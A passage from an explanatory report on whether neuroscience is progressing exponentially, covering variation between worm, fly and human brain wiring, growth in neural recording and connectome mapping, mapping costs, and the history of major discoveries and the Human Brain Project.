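Mistakes in reading the images could have created some of this variation. To limit them, three people independently marked the synapses in each worm, and the researchers kept only those that at least two had found. Fragments that nobody could trace to a cell held 0.13% of synapses. Age was another possible cause, but when the researchers compared only their two adults and the adult worm from the original 1986 map, about half of all connections still varied. The variation also followed a biological pattern, lowest in the connections from motor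 neurons to muscles and highest in the outputs of modulatory neurons. Modulatory neurons release chemicals that spread through the surrounding tissue, so they may not need precisely placed synapses.

Because the worms shared their genes and surroundings, most of this variation probably comes from chance events in development. The worm's genome has ample room to specify every connection, but evolution did not fix them all, which suggests that many do not have to be exact.

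### Two female flies

*Whole-brain annotation and multi-connectome cell typing of Drosophila* (Schlegel, Yin and colleagues, 2024) compares FlyWire, a map of all 139,255 neurons in a female fruit fly's brain, with the "hemibrain", a map of about half of another female's central brain. A fly's brain is nearly symmetrical, so the two maps provided three hemispheres to compare. The researchers counted a connection wherever one cell type had at least one synapse onto another.

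| What Schlegel and colleagues compared | Left and right sides of one brain | Two different brains |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in the number of neurons descended from the same stem cell | 3% | about 5% |
| Cell types with a different number of neurons | 1 in 6 | 1 in 3 |
| Connections that recur | about 60% | 53% |
| Synapses in the weakest quarter of matches to a 30-synapse connection | 21 or fewer | fewer than 13 |

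The table supports Allen and Greaves, because the finer measurements show more variation. Cell numbers are nearly constant, but a connection in one brain has only about an even chance of appearing in another, and connections that do recur vary greatly in strength.

The two sides of one brain differ in which connections they have almost as much as two separate brains do. Both sides have the same genes and nearly the same experience, so most of these differences must come from chance in development or from errors in mapping the connections.

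As in the worm, the unreliable connections are mostly weak. A hemibrain connection with a single synapse had a 16% chance of appearing in both FlyWire hemispheres. Connections with more than ten synapses recurred over 90% of the time. These made up 16% of connections but contained about 79% of synapses. Schlegel and colleagues wrote that "over 50% of the connectome graph is a snowflake", yet concluded that the core of the wiring is highly conserved. Both statements are correct, because the first counts all connections equally and the second gives more weight to strong ones. But biologists have little direct evidence that stronger connections matter more, and weak ones may still contribute to what the brain does.

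To find out how much of the variation was error, the researchers took an idealised map, randomly added and removed synapses at the known error rates, and repeated this many times. On average, 65% of the variation in connection strength between left and right fell within the range that errors alone could produce. They advise against interpreting any difference of 30% or less. Larger differences can be real. For example, one type of neuron that carries signals out of the brain receives 34 synapses from one partner on FlyWire's right side, but none on its left side or in the hemibrain.

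The largest difference between the two females was in the mushroom body, a centre for learning about smells. FlyWire has about 2,590 Kenyon cells on each side, while the hemibrain has 1,917. Most of the extra cells belong to one type, which is nearly twice as numerous in FlyWire. In FlyWire, each cell of this type receives signals from about 5.8 kinds of odour channel, compared with 8.8 in the hemibrain. It also receives proportionally less inhibition, so the balance between excitation and inhibition is similar in both flies. As a group, these cells supply about the same share of the input to the next neurons in the circuit in both flies. According to a mathematical model, a mushroom body with more of these cells distinguishes smells best when each cell samples fewer channels.

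This looks like degeneracy in the brain's wiring, but the evidence is anatomical, and nobody tested whether the two flies could distinguish smells equally well. In earlier experiments, when researchers added Kenyon cells by genetic manipulation, the wiring seemed to adjust in the opposite direction. A shortage of protein in the larva's diet can also increase the number of Kenyon cells, so the two flies may have differed because they ate differently.

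### A male fly

*Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, September 2026) maps a male fly's brain and nerve cord. The map contains about 166,700 neurons, the most in any connectome so far, as Januszewski and Jain noted in *A connectomics milestone* (2026). According to the paper's abstract, a comparison of the male and female brains found 8,069 cell types with the same form in both sexes, 138 that differ in form, 289 that exist only in the male and 71 only in the female. About 94% of types therefore have the same form in both sexes.

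The sex differences are concentrated in higher brain centres, while the neurons closest to the senses and muscles are mostly the same in both sexes. Even in the higher centres, the variation is orderly. For example, one family of neurons in the team's 2025 preprint has 349 members in the male and 205 in the female. Without the sex-specific cells, the counts are 199 and 201.

Individual connections were harder to compare. The team discarded weak ones, which reduced the number of connections between types from 3.74 million to 721,000. It then looked for differences between the sexes that were large compared with those between the left and right sides of the brain. The test flagged 72,200 connections between types that look the same in both sexes. After reviewing the 500 types that came up most often, the researchers reclassified fewer than five. Most of the apparent differences came from errors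 in tracing neurons or from inconsistent definitions of types, so the team excluded all 72,200 connections. It concluded that at least 6% of connections in the male's central brain, and 1% in the female's, differ between the sexes.

Other apparent sex differences disappeared when the team added a third brain or a second hemisphere. The male's smell circuits seemed to be wired differently from FlyWire's, but the hemibrain resembled the male. FlyWire was therefore the exception, probably because of how it was imaged. One visual cell type, which has one neuron on each side in the female, was missing from the first half of the male's visual system that the team mapped. It was present in the other half, which suggests that its absence was a developmental accident.

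Comparing the left and right sides of a brain cannot catch every mistake of this kind. The female brain in FlyWire had more Kenyon cells than another female's, and the surplus was the same on both sides. With only one male brain, researchers cannot always tell whether a feature is typical of males or peculiar to that male. The case that it is typical is stronger when other evidence agrees. For example, most male-specific neurons in the central brain show signs of activity in genes that control sexual development.

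### Human brains

Nobody has mapped the wiring of a whole human brain, so the evidence about human variation comes mostly from scans and anatomy. The neuroscientist William Harris summarised some of it in *No Two Human Brains Are Alike* (Nautilus, 2022). Human brains can differ up to twofold in size, and so can individual regions. Identical twins have the most similar brains, but researchers can still tell twin babies apart with 100% accuracy by the folds of the cortex. The large fold near the boundary between the areas for movement and touch is similar in nearly everyone. Folds vary more in the association areas, which combine information from different senses and support abstract thought.

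*Brain Connections Contribute to Our Unique Personalities* (Draxler, 2013) reports that Sophia Mueller and colleagues found a similar pattern in brain activity. They used magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) to scan 23 people at rest and compared how the regions of each brain were linked. In scans like these, researchers infer a link between two regions when their activity rises and falls together. People differed little in the areas for movement and the basic senses, and most in association areas towards the front and top of the brain, which are also among the areas where humans differ most from monkeys.

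These areas matter for language and reasoning, so the parts of the brain most relevant to human-level AI may also be the hardest to describe with one standard map. But 23 people is a small sample, and some of the variation may be in where regions lie. If a region is a few millimetres further forward in one person than in another, scans compared at the same point will differ even if the region works the same way in both.

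Experience can also change what a brain area does. In people blind from birth, the visual cortex responds to Braille, sounds and language. The response to language appears by age 4, but people who lose their sight as adults do not develop it even after decades. Two visual areas that look alike can therefore have quite different functions. But a common learning rule might explain both, as with the models of learning in the visual cortex.

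Scans cannot show whether circuits vary as much between people as connections do between individual worms or flies. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, point out that neither functional MRI, which tracks brain activity indirectly, nor electrodes on the scalp can resolve single neurons or spikes. A typical unit in a functional MRI scan is a cube of cortex 3 millimetres wide, which contains roughly half a million neurons. Two people could have the same signal there with different wiring, or different signals with the same cell types and rules of connection.

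### Does variation slow neuroscience down?

Allen and Greaves were right that brains differ more at finer levels of detail, at least from the number of cells to the connections between them. But a circuit's output can vary much less than its parts, as it does in the stomach circuit. Whether variation slows neuroscience depends partly on how many brains scientists need to study and what they want to know.

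As a common rule of thumb, an experiment comparing two groups needs about 16 × (*s*/*d*)² animals in each, where *s* is the spread between animals and *d* is the difference the experimenter hopes to detect. This gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of statistical significance. Suppose the number of synapses in a connection varies between flies by about 60% of its average, as the comparison of 30-synapse connections roughly implies. Researchers would then need about 64 flies in each group to detect a 30% change, perhaps after learning, and about six to detect a doubling. Connectomes are still expensive, and scientists have only a few of the fly brain.

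Needing to map more brains doesn't necessarily prevent exponential progress. Mapping 128 brains instead of one takes seven more doublings of mapping capacity. If capacity doubled every two years, the result would arrive 14 years later, but progress would continue at the same rate. To act as a complexity brake, variation would have to keep increasing the number of brains needed with each advance. The number does increase as scientists move from counting cells to measuring synapses, and perhaps again when they measure ion channels. But they don't need the finest detail for every question, and nobody has shown that the increase continues indefinitely.

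Variation can also make averages misleading. In the toy neuron whose conductances must multiply to 16, one animal might have conductances of 2 and 8 and another 8 and 2. The averages are 5 and 5, which multiply to 25, so a neuron with average conductances would not work. A researcher who measured each conductance in a different set of crabs and combined the means could make the same mistake. Measuring both conductances in the same animal avoids it but is harder, especially in a large brain.

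Degeneracy makes some goals easier to reach and others harder. Someone who only wants a circuit that produces the pyloric rhythm has many to choose from, since about one in 45 of Prinz's combinations worked. If a larger system had ten such circuits and all of them had to work, choosing all the settings at random would succeed about once in 3 × 10¹⁶ attempts. Engineers who could test each circuit separately would need about 450 attempts in total. Degeneracy therefore helps most when a system consists of modules, as Koch's suggestion about the visual cortex also assumed.

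A scientist trying to explain how one particular crab produces its rhythm has a harder task, because the rhythm alone does not identify the settings. A doctor trying to predict how a particular patient will respond to a drug has the same problem, as does anyone trying to copy an individual brain. Zanichelli and colleagues say it is unresolved which biological details a brain emulation needs. Degeneracy suggests that some can be left out, but it does not show which ones.

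Comparing cell types between flies tests whether individual variation obstructs a general description. The team that mapped the hemibrain had proposed 5,235 types based on the shapes of neurons, most of them from one hemisphere of one animal. Schlegel and colleagues looked for each type in FlyWire. They found 56% of the types without ambiguity and another 13% after merging or splitting them. They could not reliably find the remaining third, even though about 99% of hemibrain neurons had a close match in shape. This happened because experts had drawn some boundaries between types using differences peculiar to one fly.

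Schlegel and colleagues then used variation between animals to define a type. Each member of a type must resemble its counterparts in a second brain more closely than it resembles any of the neurons around it, so differences that do not recur from animal to animal cannot define a type. With this approach and earlier research, they arrived at 8,453 types covering 96% of the neurons in the fly's brain, or about 16 neurons per type. When Berg and colleagues matched the male fly to these types, they had to revise about 4% of FlyWire's neurons, whereas the earlier comparison had led to changes in over 44% of the hemibrain's types. One percentage is of neurons and the other is of types, but they suggest that the catalogue is becoming more stable rather than harder to compile with each new brain.

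A stable catalogue of neuron types lets scientists apply what they learn in one fly to others. It also reduces how much they have to measure. One successful model of much of the fly's visual system needed only 734 adjustable parameters because neurons of the same type shared them.

Mammalian brains may be harder to compare with one another than fly brains. Of the fly cell types that Schlegel and colleagues matched across brains, 59% were single neurons, which researchers can recognise individually. A cell type in the mammalian cortex can have many thousands of members, so a neuron in one brain may have no match in another, and researchers have to compare patterns of connection across populations. Atlases of gene activity in the mouse brain sort its cells into as many as 5,000 clusters, but do not yet show which of the finest divisions hold from one mouse to the next.

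## How fast recording and mapping have grown

The number of neurons that researchers can record at once has grown roughly exponentially for decades, and so has the number they can map for a given sum of money. The obstacles to recording and mapping are very different, because only recording requires a living brain.

### Neurons recorded at once

In 2011 the neuroscientists Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording gathered 56 studies from about five decades of neural recording. When they plotted the number of neurons recorded at once on a logarithmic scale, the points fell close to a straight line, which indicates exponential growth. The number had doubled every 7.4 years, give or take 0.4. They expected laboratories to reach about 1,000 neurons within 15 years. Musacchio judges in *Revisiting the Moore's law of Neuroscience, 15 years later* that this forecast has largely held, since recordings of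 hundreds to thousands of neurons are now routine.

Much of the growth came from chip manufacturing. Neuropixels probes are silicon needles with shanks 70 micrometres wide and 20 thick. The first version had about 960 recording sites and a later one about 10,000, although a probe can read only some of its sites at a time. Each site picks up signals from several nearby neurons, so software has to work out which neuron produced each spike, a process called spike sorting. *Past, present and future of spike sorting techniques* noted in 2015 that the increase in recorded neurons owed much more to better hardware than to better sorting.

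Estimates of the doubling time for the number of neurons recorded at once vary widely. Stevenson Lab's *Tracking Advances in Neural Recording*, a running list of electrode recordings, still gives about 7 years. But in *Large-scale neural recordings call for new insights to link brain and behavior* (2021), Urai, Doiron and colleagues found that growth after 2011 had outpaced the original forecast. Other fits to the electrode data give 3.5 to 6 years, and a fit to imaging data gives about 2 years.

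The gap between electrodes and imaging partly reflects what they measure. In calcium imaging, neurons carry a protein that glows when calcium enters the cell after a spike, and a microscope films them. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the largest calcium recordings grew from a few thousand neurons in 2008 to about a million in the mouse cortex, while electrode recordings grew from a few hundred to several thousand. But the glow fades slowly, so imaging often blurs spikes that an electrode would separate. A microscope that covers more neurons also tends to measure each one less often. In larval zebrafish, one microscope recorded about 40,000 neurons 3.3 times a second and another 6,000 neurons nearly 26 times a second. Both took between 130,000 and 155,000 measurements a second, although the first covered almost seven times as many neurons.

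To account for this trade-off, Zanichelli and colleagues counted measurements instead of neurons. They multiplied the number of neurons by the sampling rate, capped at 200 per second, and found roughly a hundredfold increase since 2008, or a doubling about every two and a half years. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a short summary of the same project, reports that data acquisition has grown about fivefold per decade since the 1980s, which is a doubling every 4.3 years.

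The growth curve also depends on which studies it includes. A curve through the largest recording of each year tracks the best-equipped laboratories, while one that includes all the studies is closer to common practice. The two can diverge for years after a new instrument appears.

Even with the same studies, the estimated doubling time depends on how the curve is fitted. A straight line on a logarithmic scale gives every study equal weight. A Poisson regression, a standard method for counts, gives more weight to the big recordings, most of which are recent, and yields a doubling time of about 4.5 years. Allowing the doubling time to shrink over time gives a current value of 3.6 years. Kurzweil saw this kind of growth, a "double exponential", in computing. Growth has probably sped up, but several curves fit the past data fairly well and give very different forecasts.

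### Extrapolating to a whole brain

If electrodes can now record 5,000 neurons at once, recording all 86 billion neurons in the human brain would take about 24 more doublings. That is a 17-million-fold increase, and 2²⁴ is about 17 million.

| Starting point and doubling time | Years to a whole mouse brain (75 million neurons) | Years to a whole human brain (86 billion neurons) |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 neurons by electrode, 7.4 years | 103 | 178 |
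| 5,000 neurons by electrode, 3.5 years | 49 | 84 |
| 1 million neurons by imaging, 2 years | 12 | 33 |

The estimates depend far more on the doubling time than on the starting point. Even if electrodes could already record 50,000 neurons, the longest estimate would fall by only 25 years. Urai and colleagues gave a similarly wide range for the mouse, from two decades to more than a century.

Stevenson and Kording admitted that recording every neuron in a human brain sounded absurd, but pointed out that forecasts about computers had once sounded absurd too. They also listed reasons the trend might end, including tissue damage, fading fluorescent dyes and the difficulty of spike sorting.

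### Limits inside living tissue

In *Physical Principles for Scalable Neural Recording* (2013), Marblestone, Zamft and colleagues worked out what it would take to record every neuron in a mouse brain 1,000 times a second. At one bit per neuron per measurement, this would produce 75 billion bits a second. Computers can handle that much data, but getting the signals out of the brain is harder.

The main problem with electrodes is their range. The voltage from a spike shrinks by a factor of about 2.7 for every 28 micrometres it travels. Right beside the electrode, it is at most about 100 times as strong as the background noise, so it disappears into the noise after 28 × ln 100, or about 130 micrometres. Covering the brain at that range would take about 130,000 recording sites. But each site would have some 800 neurons within range, and current software can separate only about ten, so researchers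 would need 7.5 million sites.

Even if better electrodes made the signal ten times as strong relative to the noise, the range would only increase to 190 micrometres. Better software could help more, but Marblestone and colleagues estimated that even ideal sorting could separate only about 100 neurons per site, which would still require 750,000 sites. The wires could be thin enough to take up less than 1% of the brain's volume, but it would be harder to put millions of them in place without cutting blood vessels or long-range connections.

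Recording with light avoids the wires but heats the brain. Marblestone and colleagues set the safe limit at 2 °C of warming, which a mouse brain would probably reach if it absorbed about 40 milliwatts. Two-photon microscopy, the usual way to film neurons below the surface, fires short pulses of infrared laser light at them. Sending one pulse to every neuron 1,000 times a second would deliver about 10 watts, or 250 times the 40-milliwatt limit. Much brighter fluorescent indicators of neural activity could reduce this to about 100 milliwatts. Neurons that produced their own infrared light might need only a tenth of a milliwatt, but that calculation assumed an indicator that did not exist.

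Tissue also scatters light, so two-photon microscopes reach only 0.6 to 0.8 millimetres into the cortex and three-photon microscopes about 1 to 1.3. Some parts of a mouse brain are several millimetres deep. Researchers have therefore reached a million neurons by imaging the most accessible part of the brain. Magnetic resonance imaging can cover the whole brain, but the movement of water molecules limits its resolution to about 40 micrometres, nearly twice the typical spacing between neurons in mouse cortex.

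Marblestone and colleagues called their figures first approximations. They found that every existing method needed improvements of several orders of magnitude, but they did not find that physics rules out recording a whole mouse brain. Kurzweil could therefore still be right that a new method takes over when an old one reaches its limit. One candidate is a molecular "ticker tape", in which each neuron would record its activity in a strand of DNA or RNA for scientists to read later. In *Of Toasters and Molecular Ticker Tapes*, Kording (2011) thought that molecular biology might advance even faster than computer chips. The ticker tape seems physically possible, but in 2013 nobody had demonstrated one in neurons.

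A human brain has nearly 3,000 times the volume of a mouse's, and researchers cannot take the same risks with it. Zanichelli and colleagues consider it infeasible to cover a human brain with electrodes, because of the number of implants and the tissue's reaction to them. The table's extrapolations for humans therefore assume methods that nobody has yet developed.

### What researchers have recorded and mapped

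In 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues surveyed progress on five species. Their figures follow, with the male fly connectome of Berg and colleagues included.

| Species and number of neurons | Recorded at once, neuron by neuron | Mapped at the level of synapses |
|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans*, 300 | About half | About ten connectomes |
| Larval zebrafish, 100,000 | About 80%, roughly once a second | Whole brains imaged, with proofreading unfinished |
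| Fruit fly, 140,000 | Tens of thousands of neurons | Complete female brain; complete male brain and nerve cord |
| Mouse, 75 million | About 1%, all in the cortex | 1 cubic millimetre (0.2% of the brain), mostly not proofread |
| Human, 86 billion | Tiny volumes, in patients | 1 cubic millimetre (0.00007% of the brain), mostly not proofread |

The number of neurons is not the only obstacle to recording them all. Researchers have recorded a million neurons in a mouse, but nobody had recorded more than 90% of the worm's 300 at once. The worm's body bends and stretches as it moves, which makes its neurons hard to follow. In one set of experiments, researchers imaged about 150 neurons in each worm's head 1.7 times a second for 16 minutes. Across all five species, recordings last less than 1% of an animal's life, and most miss the chemical signals that neurons exchange outside synapses.

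Mapping has advanced further in the fly because it takes place after death. Researchers preserve the brain chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software then traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes, a step called proofreading. Preserved tissue cannot overheat, and imaging can take as long as necessary. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore expect mapping to scale to whole mammalian brains, while recordings from those brains remain sparse. Scientists would then have to infer much of what a neuron does from its structure.

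### The cost of mapping a neuron

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the original worm connectome of 1986 cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money, and that recent work on larval zebrafish costs about $100 per neuron. This 165-fold fall over 39 years means the cost has halved about every 5.3 years. At that rate, it would reach $1 around 2060. But a chart in *State of Brain Emulation 2025* shows it approaching $1 by about 2030, which would require it to halve every nine months from 2025.

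Proofreading would have to become much cheaper. A single error can attach a long branch to the wrong cell, and an axon one millimetre long may pass through 50,000 images. Correcting the nearby branches of one pyramidal neuron, the main type in the mouse cortex, takes about 40 hours. That costs $400 at $10 an hour, and a laboratory that hires a company may pay $500 to $1,000. AI is already reducing this labour.

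Even if proofreading were free, mapping a mouse brain would still cost more than $1 per neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that the imaging would occupy twenty of the fastest electron microscopes for about four years, or 700,000 machine-hours. They estimate that each microscope costs $1,000 to $5,000 an hour to run. The imaging would therefore cost between $0.7 billion and $3.5 billion, or $9 to $47 for each of the mouse's 75 million neurons.

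Expansion microscopy could change this by letting researchers use cheaper microscopes. They embed tissue in a gel that swells in water, which moves the synapses far enough apart for a light microscope to distinguish them. One such method, LICONN, captures about 17 million voxels (three-dimensional pixels) a second. The fastest electron microscopes capture about 200 million, but they cost far more than the standard microscope LICONN uses. The forecast for 2030 depends on the costs of imaging and proofreading both falling much faster than the cost of mapping has in the past.

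The cost per neuron matters because the human brain has about 86 billion neurons. At $100 per neuron, a human connectome would cost $8.6 trillion, and at $1, $86 billion. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* uses budgets of $1 billion for a mouse and $100 billion for a human as thresholds. These correspond to about $13 and $1.16 per neuron, which the historical trend would reach around 2040 and 2060, respectively. Storage would be another large expense. Uncompressed images of a human brain would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, compared with an estimated 16 zettabytes of total digital storage worldwide in 2025. Compression methods tested on smaller samples have reduced the data up to 128-fold.

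The work needed per neuron differs between species, but all these dates are based on it being the same. The worm has about 17 chemical synapses per neuron, while the mapped cubic millimetre of mouse cortex has more than 4,000. A larval zebrafish has about 800 cubic micrometres of brain per neuron, a mouse about 5,600 and a human about 14,000. If a cubic millimetre of tissue cost the same to map in all three, the $100 per zebrafish neuron would become about $700 per mouse neuron and $1,700 per human neuron.

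The trend from worm to zebrafish therefore mixes technical progress with differences between animals. It also compares very different kinds of work, since the worm's mappers spent years tracing neurons with coloured pens on printed images. The costs over time of mapping the same tissue to the same standard would be much better evidence of how fast the technology is improving. Zanichelli and colleagues say that nobody can yet compile such a series for neuron tracing, because published studies differ in image quality, computing power and what they set out to trace.

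### What researchers gain from more neurons

Stevenson and Kording also tested how much recording more neurons improves predictions of a single neuron's spikes. One kind of model predicts each neuron's firing only from what the animal sees or how it moves, so recording more neurons does not improve its prediction for any one of them. Another kind also uses the activity of the other recorded neurons. Its accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of neurons recorded, in both the motor cortex and the visual cortex.

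If *N* is the number of neurons, this means that

accuracy ≈ *a* + *b* log₂ *N*,

where *a* and *b* are constants. Each doubling of *N* adds the same amount, *b*. Going from 100 neurons to 200 improves the prediction as much as going from 10,000 to 20,000. If *N* doubles every 7.4 years, accuracy rises by *b* every 7.4 years, so exponential growth in recordings produces only linear improvement. This is the pattern that the complexity brake requires.

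The result applies to sparse recordings, which capture only a small fraction of the neurons that influence the one researchers are predicting. Stevenson and Kording expected accuracy to level off once a recording included most of the relevant inputs. Returns would then be worse than logarithmic, though perhaps only because little was left to predict. The rate of improvement also depends on how far apart the neurons are and how strongly their activity is correlated. The formula is therefore a poor guide to what a whole-brain recording would provide.

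In a different test with more encouraging results, Simeon and colleagues (2024), whose work Zanichelli and colleagues describe, trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms to predict the worms' future neural activity. In the type of network that improved most with extra data, each doubling of the data divided the error by about 1.57. If this trend held, extending good predictions from 20 time steps to 180 would take about 30 times as much data, or recordings from about 8,400 worms.

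Increasing the reach of the predictions ninefold would take thirty times the data, so reach would grow more slowly than the data but faster than logarithmically. If the same relationship continued to hold and the data doubled every 7.4 years, reach would double about every 11 years, which is still exponential improvement. The forecast extends well beyond the data that Simeon and colleagues had, and it concerns recordings from more animals, not more neurons in one animal. Still, it suggests that the return on data depends on the task and on the measure of success.

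Both tests measure prediction, but a recording can be useful in other ways. Urai and colleagues point out that large recordings sometimes make the brain look simpler. The activity of many neurons is often a mixture of a few shared patterns, which small samples could not reveal. In one experiment on the visual cortex, the strongest shared pattern predicted an animal's choices almost as well as the full recording did. Finding such a pattern brings a sudden gain rather than a steady one with each doubling, and scientists who know of it can sometimes return to smaller recordings.

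Researchers disagree about whether data is still the main shortage. Kording expected better tools to shift the bottleneck from obtaining data to interpreting it. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* still names experimental data, not hardware or algorithms, as the main barrier to better brain emulations. Different goals may explain much of the disagreement. Building an emulation requires setting the properties of each neuron and synapse, so more measurements help directly. Researchers looking for an explanation may already have more measurements than existing theories can organise.

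Urai and colleagues suggest a way to test how much recording more neurons adds to an analysis. In worms, zebrafish and hydra, researchers can record most of the nervous system, discard the data from some of the neurons and repeat the analysis. If a tenth of the neurons led to the same conclusions as all of them, a complete recording would be unnecessary for the question being studied.

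## Discoveries, large projects and expert forecasts

Neuroscientists have no agreed way to measure understanding of the brain, so they can't plot its growth as they can the number of neurons recorded or the cost per neuron mapped. The evidence on whether understanding has grown faster is indirect and comes from the dates of major discoveries, studies of research productivity, the outcome of a very large European project and surveys of scientists.

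### The discoveries Allen and Greaves cited

Allen and Greaves gave three examples of breakthroughs that arrived unpredictably: cortical columns, long-term potentiation and neuroplasticity, which is the brain's ability to reorganise itself.

Vernon Mountcastle described cortical columns in 1957, after recording from the part of a cat's cortex that handles touch. When he pushed an electrode straight down, the neurons along its path tended to respond to the same kind of stimulus, such as pressure on the skin or the movement of a joint, but on a slanted path the kind of stimulus changed abruptly. He concluded that the cortex is organised in vertical columns, and David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel soon found columns in the visual cortex too. The discovery depended on a recent invention, an electrode fine enough to record single neurons. It also made the brain look simpler, and Kurzweil's belief that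 the cortex repeats one module draws heavily on it. But in 2005 Jonathan Horton and Daniel Adams called the column "a structure without a function", because after almost fifty years nobody had shown what it was for.

Terje Lømo, a doctoral student in Oslo, discovered long-term potentiation in 1966 as a side observation. He was studying how a rabbit's hippocampus, a region important for memory, responds to bursts of electrical stimulation. After a few bursts, the same input produced a stronger response, and the change lasted. He reported this in a short conference abstract, and he and Timothy Bliss published full experiments only in 1973. Their work gave neuroscientists a good candidate for how a brain stores a memory, although the psychologist Donald Hebb had proposed the general idea in 1949. In the 1980s other researchers identified a receptor that triggers the change and showed that rats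 learn a maze poorly when a drug blocks that receptor.

The discovery of neuroplasticity is harder to date. Hubel and Wiesel found that closing a kitten's eye for a few weeks permanently changed its visual cortex, while closing an adult cat's eye did not, and many neuroscientists came to think of adult sensory areas as fixed. In 1983 Michael Merzenich, Jon Kaas and colleagues cut a nerve serving part of the hand in adult monkeys. Over the following weeks and months, much of the cortex that had responded to that part of the hand began responding to neighbouring skin. Biologists still disagree about how far such changes go. Tamar Makin and John Krakauer argued in 2023 that in many classic cases the brain uses connections it already had, rather than giving an area a new function.

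These discoveries were as irregular as Allen and Greaves said, but irregular events can still follow an exponential curve. For example, a Geiger counter beside a decaying source clicks at random, but its average click rate closely follows an exponential curve.

Three dates are also too few to reveal a trend. Suppose scientists take about twenty years to recognise a milestone, so a list drawn up in 2011 effectively covers 1950 to 1990. If milestones arrived at random but at a steady average rate, their average date would be 1970. If the rate doubled every twenty years, the average would be between 1974 and 1975. The three dates, 1957, 1973 and 1983, average 1971, but with so few events, chance typically moves the average by six or seven years in either direction. Telling the two patterns apart reliably would take about 50 milestones, chosen without favouring any period.

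Choosing the discoveries fairly may be the harder part. In 2001 Kurzweil estimated that the overall rate of technical progress was doubling every decade. If neuroscience had about one discovery of this rank per decade until the early 1980s and then followed his rule, the next four decades should have brought 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 30 more. A neuroscientist sympathetic to Kurzweil could probably list 30, perhaps starting with grid cells, neurons discovered in 2005 that fire at regularly spaced places as an animal moves around. A sceptic could reject most of them, and nobody has a rule for deciding which discoveries count.

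In a 2018 article in *The Atlantic*, Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen reported asking scientists to compare pairs of Nobel-winning discoveries. In physiology or medicine, the prize that covers most of neuroscience, the scientists rated later discoveries as only slightly more important than earlier ones. Spending and the number of scientists had grown enormously over the decades. This pattern resembles the complexity brake, but the method cannot detect an increase in the number of important discoveries, because a committee awards a fixed number of prizes each year.

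### How much effort progress takes

The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured effort more directly. They divided progress in a field into two factors:

growth rate of results = research productivity × number of researchers.

For computer chips, Bloom and colleagues measured results by the number of transistors on a chip, which kept doubling about every two years. By 2014, keeping up this pace took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity had therefore fallen by about 7% a year, halving roughly every ten years. They found declines in most of the other cases they studied, including crop yields and several areas of medicine, but they did not study neuroscience.

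Chips are Kurzweil's best example of exponential growth, yet each advance took more effort than the last. Growth stayed exponential for decades because companies kept hiring more researchers. Progress can therefore remain exponential despite a complexity brake if the number of researchers or their productivity grows fast enough to compensate.

Neuroscience grew quickly for decades. The Society for Neuroscience went from about 500 members at its founding in 1969 to about 40,000 by 2010, doubling every six or seven years. If the work had become harder at the same rate as in the chip industry, that growth would have been more than enough to keep progress exponential. Membership then levelled off. Membership is a crude proxy for the number of researchers, but if the field has also stopped growing, better tools alone would have to make up for the work getting harder.

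Bloom and colleagues also use a strict measure of productivity. A quantity that rises from 100 to 110 and then to 120 grows by 10% and then by about 9%. If the same number of people produced both increases, their productivity has fallen on this measure, even though they added 10 each time. The measure suits the question of whether progress is exponential, but a decline doesn't mean that researchers are achieving less in absolute terms.

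Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk (2023) used citations instead. They reasoned that when a paper changes a field's direction, later papers cite it without citing the older work it built on. If six later papers cite only the new paper, four cite both it and its references, and ten cite only the references, the new paper's score is (6 − 4)/20, or 0.1, on a scale from −1 to 1. Across 45 million papers, the average score fell by more than 90% between 1945 and 2010 in every broad field. Their main results group neuroscience with the rest of the life sciences and biomedicine.

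Much of this decline may come from the data. A paper with no recorded references scores 1 as soon as anyone cites it, because the database can't show whether later papers also cite its references. Vincent Holst and colleagues (2024) found that such records were much more common among older papers, and that most of the decline disappeared without them. Park and colleagues replied that a decline remained after they controlled for the problem. Other critics pointed out that reference lists have become longer, which makes later papers more likely to cite both a paper and its sources, whatever the paper contributed.

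Park and colleagues also found that the number of highly disruptive papers per year had stayed fairly stable, while the total number of papers had grown sharply. If each highly disruptive paper counted as one unit of progress, science as a whole would have advanced at a steady rate, as Linden thought brain science did. But this conclusion depends on a disputed measure of disruption and on treating all such papers as equally important.

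### Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project

Henry Markram, a neuroscientist at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, began the Blue Brain Project in 2005 with a supercomputer from IBM. He wanted to reconstruct brain tissue in software, neuron by neuron, starting with a small piece of rat cortex. In a 2009 talk, he said his team could build a human brain in ten years.

In January 2013 the European Commission chose Markram's proposal for the Human Brain Project as one of two "flagship" research programmes, each with a planned budget of about €1 billion over a decade. The project's most prominent goal was to simulate the whole human brain. In July 2014 more than 150 scientists sent the Commission an open letter, which several hundred others later signed. They objected to the project's secretive management and to a decision to drop much of the research on cognition from its core,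 and they threatened a boycott. Peter Dayan, a computational neuroscientist in London, said it was radically premature to attempt a large-scale simulation of the human brain. A mediation committee largely agreed with the critics in 2015, and the project replaced its leadership, including Markram.

The Human Brain Project ended in September 2023 after spending about €607 million, of which the European Union paid €406 million. It had produced more than 3,000 publications, an online research platform called EBRAINS and two types of brain-inspired computer. Its researchers built an atlas of the human brain from 23 brains, which shows how much the position of each region varies from person to person. Doctors began a clinical trial of personalised brain models for planning epilepsy surgery. By the time the project ended, nobody had simulated a human brain in the detail that its founder, Henry Markram,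 had promised.

Blue Brain continued separately until the end of 2024. Its best-known result, from 2015, was a model of 31,000 neurons in about a third of a cubic millimetre of young rat cortex, and a later version had 4.2 million neurons. The human brain has about 20,000 times as many, but the main difficulty was a lack of biological detail rather than size. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported a simulation with 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has, by using very simple model neurons and inferring connections from brain scans. Blue Brain's 2015 model had 207 subtypes of neuron, which allows about 43,000 kinds of connection from one subtype to another. Experimenters had measured only a small fraction, so the team filled in the rest using general rules, such as where axons and dendrites come close enough to touch.

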